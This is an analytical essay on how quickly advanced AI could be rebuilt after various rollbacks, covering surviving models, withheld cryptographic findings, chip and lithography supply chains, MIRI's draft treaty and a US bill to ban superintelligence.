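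Epoch AI's follow-up tests more closely resemble the situation of a rebuilder who has the published method. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the paper during training, and in another test the researchers gave Fable 5 the full text. None of them matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the human technique but abandoned the attempt after several experiments went badly. A paper was not enough for these models, or for the builders of the TEA laser. However, the experiment covered only one technique, and the newer models did better than the older two.

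Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness because their tasks are narrow and the answers are easy to check.

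These findings are compatible with AI's large share of the coding. Writing code is much of the work in AI research, but someone still has to decide what to try and recognise when a result is wrong. An AI system could therefore replace many of the engineers needed to repeat a documented training run, but few of the researchers needed to recover a lost method, which favours anyone rebuilding from good records. AI's weaknesses may not last, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that publicly available models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

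A surviving model would therefore preserve some of the know-how for building its replacement, and any number of teams could consult copies of it. If a rollback removed the most advanced models but left last year's open-weight ones in circulation, anyone with a server to run one would still have a model that can program competently.

Removing every capable model would slow rebuilding, because staff who had handed most of their coding to AI would have to do it themselves and might be out of practice. Nobody has measured how quickly programmers lose this skill, so it would be unwise to count on a long delay.

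### Withheld findings and rediscovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government but are trying to keep the details secret. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

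The day before, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing a weakness, particularly while people need time to fix it, but opposes slowing the research that finds weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement cites her article with approval.

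The circumstances support Goldwasser's prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have found the same weaknesses, but both found some within a few months, which suggests that other developers with equally capable models could too. Those developers also now know there are weaknesses to find, just as the Soviet government knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. The two companies could hardly have kept the weaknesses' existence secret, since users of the affected cryptography need a reason to replace it.

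Secrecy can still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough:

time until someone else finds the weakness > time needed to replace the cryptography.

The two companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards without the weaknesses in the first half of 2027. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber attack skills. If the same lag applied here, starting when the companies release the models they were testing, the companies might finish in time. Hospitals, banks and governments with older equipment may well take longer. Depending on the weakness, replacing the cryptography might also come too late to protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

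## Chips and data centres as the part of AI that can be dismantled

People can copy weights, papers and code at almost no cost, but every extra chip has to be made in a factory. This makes chips the part of AI that most resembles fissile material, and the part that people could physically dismantle in a rollback.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty around this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under their treaty, inspectors would track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium.

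### Chips compared with fissile material

The specialised chips that AI developers use, and the fast memory that goes with them, are hard to make. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and two or three firms dominate the memory market.

Chips and data centres also leave traces. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect its power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth of that size.

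The comparison is much weaker on quantity. Less than a critical mass of plutonium can't explode at all, whereas a developer with too few chips can simply train for longer. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 per second).

A training run of 10^24 operations takes 28 hours on 10,000 chips and two years on 16, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. That speed is optimistic. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second used in the earlier retraining examples, both runs would take two and a half times as long.

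Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Eight recent chips in one server can run a model with a trillion weights. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and satellites will not find an installation that small.

Fissile material is also easier than chips to sort into safe and dangerous kinds. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues suggest linking chips with slow cables to hinder training, which moves far more data between chips than running a model does. This would be somewhat like keeping uranium at low enrichment, but the owner could undo it by changing the cables.

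### How many chips there are, and how long they last

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, reported that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total capacity had since been growing 2.6-fold a year. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026.

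The capacity factories add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. It grew faster in 2023, and Epoch AI isn't sure whether growth is still slowing or buyers are waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Most of these chips are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, so an inspector could see a large share of the world's AI hardware by visiting a few dozen sites.

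The rest is harder to trace. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock at the time. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion leaving for China, a gap that suggests smuggling.

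The Chinese government could probably find many smuggled chips if it wanted to, but foreign inspectors who relied on sales records would miss them. Gathered in one place, 660,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^26 operations in under two days.

Good measurements of how long AI chips last are scarce. Scher and colleagues say only that chips typically last a few years, which may describe when owners replace them more than when they break. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times during 54 days on 16,384 H100s. If every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, 62% of a stock would still work after five years and 39% after ten.

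Restarting or repairing a chip fixes some faults, so a carefully kept stock might last longer, although its owner would eventually run out of spare parts. Chips still age far faster than bomb material such as plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years.

### The machines that make the chips

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called photolithography. The most precise machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has made them commercially. Each costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

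Low, Turner and Dean (2026) note in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. ASML shipped its first EUV tool in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. Toolmakers and chipmakers have to work together for years to turn a machine that produces light, or even a few working chips, into one that a factory can rely on.

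Chip-making may be the part of AI that relies most on tacit knowledge. Knowledge of EUV lithography is spread across ASML, its suppliers and its customers' factories, so probably no single company could write it all down. MacKenzie described weapon designers' judgment as similarly collective, but within one laboratory.

China is testing how far money, people and old parts can make up for not having an EUV machine, which ASML has never sold it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded compound in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, recounts that the team included former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered parts of the company's machines. Some staff worked under false names. TrendForce (2025) adds that the prototype used components from older ASML machines. The government wanted the prototype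 to make working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

Recruiters offered former ASML staff signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan, about €700,000, according to IO+. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been in charge of light source technology at ASML. Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

The prototype could produce EUV light but still hadn't made any chips by August, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese components and would be on sale within three to five years. Its reported performance is far below what a factory needs, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.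 An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* implied an even longer wait, since ASML took another fifteen years from that stage.

The former employees seem to have brought the part of the job they knew, producing the light. They could not bring the suppliers or the years of adjustment inside a working factory. Laboratories building a TEA laser also needed people who had made one work, but they could buy everything else. Export controls have cut China off from parts as well as advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from missing skill.

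Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, focus their light through a layer of very pure water. By printing each layer of a chip in several passes, a factory can use them to make 7-nanometre chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC first produced in 2018. In June 2026, Low and colleagues forecast large-scale use of Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s.

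A month later The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion machines, with the first due at three Chinese chipmakers before the end of the year. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents this as damaging to the forecast. It may be, but Low and colleagues were forecasting large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips, which requires much more than a first delivery of machines. James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and replacing them at five a year would take 36 years.

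Money can speed up the work of organising suppliers and chipmakers. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei backing lithography suppliers and introducing them to chipmakers, which should help build the kind of network ASML already has.

### Four rollbacks and their rebuild times

Suppose a developer wants to rebuild a model that took 10^26 operations to train. Every copy of the weights is gone, but the developer still has its code, data and staff. It plans to use 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would do the arithmetic in 12 days. Suppose also that retraining takes three months in all, including later stages of training, tests and a failed run or two. The table gives the rebuild time after four increasingly thorough rollbacks. The durations are assumptions, except for the time the arithmetic takes.

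| Rollback | What sets the date | Rebuild time | What still runs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Models deleted, chips kept | Training and testing | 3 months | Any surviving model, for any number of users |
| (b) Chips destroyed too, factories kept | Making and installing new chips | 8 months | Surviving models, on chips that inspectors missed |
| (c) Factories closed and stripped too | Making lithography machines again | About 9 years | The same, on fewer chips each year |
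| (d) Research restricted too | The same, unless hidden chips are enough | Up to about 9 years | The same, with little improvement in the models |

In case (a) the developer can start on the first day, because everything slow to replace has survived.

Case (b) adds only the five months allowed in the table for turning blank silicon into installed servers. After that, supply is plentiful. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone would ship 100,000 H100-equivalents in under five days.

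Even the whole world's stock would come back quickly. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, then

share of the stock that is less than a year old = 1 − 1/2.6 = 62%.

Factories working at that year's average pace would replace every chip in about 20 months, so a government would gain little by destroying chips and leaving the factories open.

Case (c) depends on what "closed" means. If workers lock the factory and leave the machines inside, the owner might restart it within a year or two. The nine years assume that governments scrap the lithography machines and that ASML and its suppliers also shut down. In this example, remaking the machines from surviving drawings, with some of the old staff, takes six years, during which new factory buildings go up. Adjusting the production line takes another two years, and the eight months of case (b) follow. Scher and colleagues similarly think a country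 might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure if the world had decommissioned its chips and the chip supply chain.

A rebuilder in a hurry could settle for immersion lithography machines and 7-nanometre chips, much as a state could settle for a crude bomb. The rebuilder would need more chips and more electricity than with more advanced chips, but would probably finish years earlier.

Closing the factories would also be extremely expensive, because some of the production lines that make AI chips also make phone chips. A government could instead ban only AI chips, which are easy to recognise by their large, fast memory. But the lines would keep running and their staff would stay in practice, so the rebuild would look much more like case (b).

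All of these times assume that inspectors find every large group of chips. If they miss one, its owner doesn't need a factory. Because methods improve, the owner may even do best to wait before starting. If training would take D years with today's methods, and the computing needed falls s-fold each year, then an owner who waits t years finishes after

t + D ÷ s^t years.

The next table gives the shortest total for the same model.

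| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Methods stay as they are | 1.2-fold saving a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 198 years | 25 years | 5.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 100 | 32 years | 15 years | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |

The central estimate for recent progress is sixfold, while Scher and colleagues use a threefold rate. If either rate continued, even 16 hidden chips would produce the model before the new factories in case (c) opened. But progress would probably slow once researchers lost their large clusters, and 16 chips may have too little memory to train the model at all.

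Restricting research, as in case (d), is meant to keep the annual saving low. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce a sixfold annual saving to about 1.2-fold (6^0.1 ≈ 1.2). With 16 hidden chips, the wait would then grow from about four years to 25, and the date would again depend on the factories.

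Restricting research would make no difference to an owner of 10,000 hidden chips, who could start at once. Research limits are therefore most useful after inspectors have found all but the smallest clusters.

### What the draft agreement would leave in place

MIRI's draft would keep both the chips and the factories. It is closest to case (a), with inspectors watching. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Owners could keep running existing models.

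Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place them in a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors would count a broken chip as a working one until they had certified its destruction. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the treaty's council could cap production to prevent any country from building up a large reserve.

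Scher and colleagues compare how quickly a cluster could reach the limit with how quickly they expect authorities to register clusters of that size.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities would have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
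| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The two columns match closely, which is a sensible way to set priorities, but the last column describes a plan that nobody has tried. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how easily anyone could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

The draft treaty's weak point is how quickly a government could rebuild a model after openly breaking the agreement. A government that expelled the inspectors could retrain the model in case (a) within three months, probably less time than other governments would need to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that keeping the chips makes breakout too quick. The draft gathers the chips together partly to make them easier to disable, and it also allows for switches that would let the treaty's council shut them down remotely. Scher and colleagues cite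 an estimate that secure versions of these switches would take two to five years to develop.

They considered destroying the chips instead and decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth losing everything chips are used for. Their case is stronger than it first appears, because inspectors would still have to search for hidden clusters, which are just as dangerous whether governments destroy the declared chips or monitor them with cameras. Destruction would help only against a government that took back its declared chips, and it would add just five months to the breakout time unless the chip factories were destroyed too.

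Simply halting production would be slower still. At Meta's fault rate, the world would lose half its chips in a little over seven years.

The draft deals with surviving knowledge mainly by monitoring the people who have it. Governments would interview researchers who used to do restricted work, track where they are employed, and place auditors in organisations that might resume it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people matter most. They cite the Moscow centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for keeping experts in peaceful jobs.

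That group is small enough to track, and much smaller than the workforce of Russia's closed cities. But the South Africans who did business with the Khan network had never been on a list of bomb designers. Their equivalents in AI might be engineers at a cloud company or a memory supplier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main chip companies employ about a million people.

The draft doesn't try to recall methods or weights that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, but would forbid anyone from improving one with more than 10^23 operations.

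### What the American bill would destroy

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

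Destroying the model would by itself achieve only case (a). The bill relies on the ban, the agency's monitoring and the threat of prison to stop the developer from making another. These measures could work well on an American company with named managers, as sworn statements did for the FTC's deletion orders, but they would have much less effect on a foreign company that had obtained the method. The bill directs the government to address that problem through international agreements and tools such as export controls. The summary does not propose a register of chips.

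Part of the definition does deal with latent capability, covering a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as one that already does. A developer therefore couldn't stay within the law by halting development when a system was one short training run away from the forbidden level. The rule would be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably predict what a little more training would bring out.

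### Objections to restricting research

Forbidden research is hard to define. MIRI's draft would ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across small, scattered clusters, and improvements in chips and chip manufacturing. It exempts work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, that doesn't advance general abilities. An international office would decide doubtful cases and revise the definition as the field changed.

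For runs above 10^22 operations, the draft avoids much of the problem by allowing only methods on an approved list. Below that level the boundary is still vague, and some important ideas start there, such as Muon, the training method from a public speed contest, which would have looked like a hobby project.

Small experiments are also hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the methods behind two leading models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers eventually need big clusters to find out which ideas work at full scale. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large run on monitored chips, a cheat could develop a better method in secret but could not use it on those chips.

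Scher would rely mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. This approach should deter companies and most individuals. A government that hid both its researchers and its chips would be much harder to catch, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

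Restricting research would reduce scientific freedom, and the people proposing the limits acknowledge this. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary. They point to American law, which has treated nuclear weapons information as secret by default since 1946. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested it. Scher also warns that governments could use the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

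The nuclear precedent shows that a government can keep a field secret for decades, but it is a poor guide to how much secrecy would disrupt work on AI. Few people outside state laboratories ever needed to design a warhead, whereas universities and ordinary companies use and publish AI methods every day.

Finally, the computing needed for a dangerous system might fall anyway, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues give for limiting research. If it fell by a factor of three each year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they don't think anyone should do. A sudden advance would be worse because it would come with little warning. They estimate that the Transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress. They also admit that their agreement would fail if an entirely different approach to AI succeeded with far fewer chips.

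AI systems that can do research are a more immediate difficulty. A secret project today needs both chips and experts from a fairly small pool, so inspectors have two ways to find it. Scher points out that once models are good enough at AI research, such a project will need only chips. The draft treaty would forbid training models that good, but developers may already have published the weights of one before any treaty took effect. A secret project could then run that model on an eight-chip server instead of recruiting experts, though it would still need more chips to test the model's ideas.
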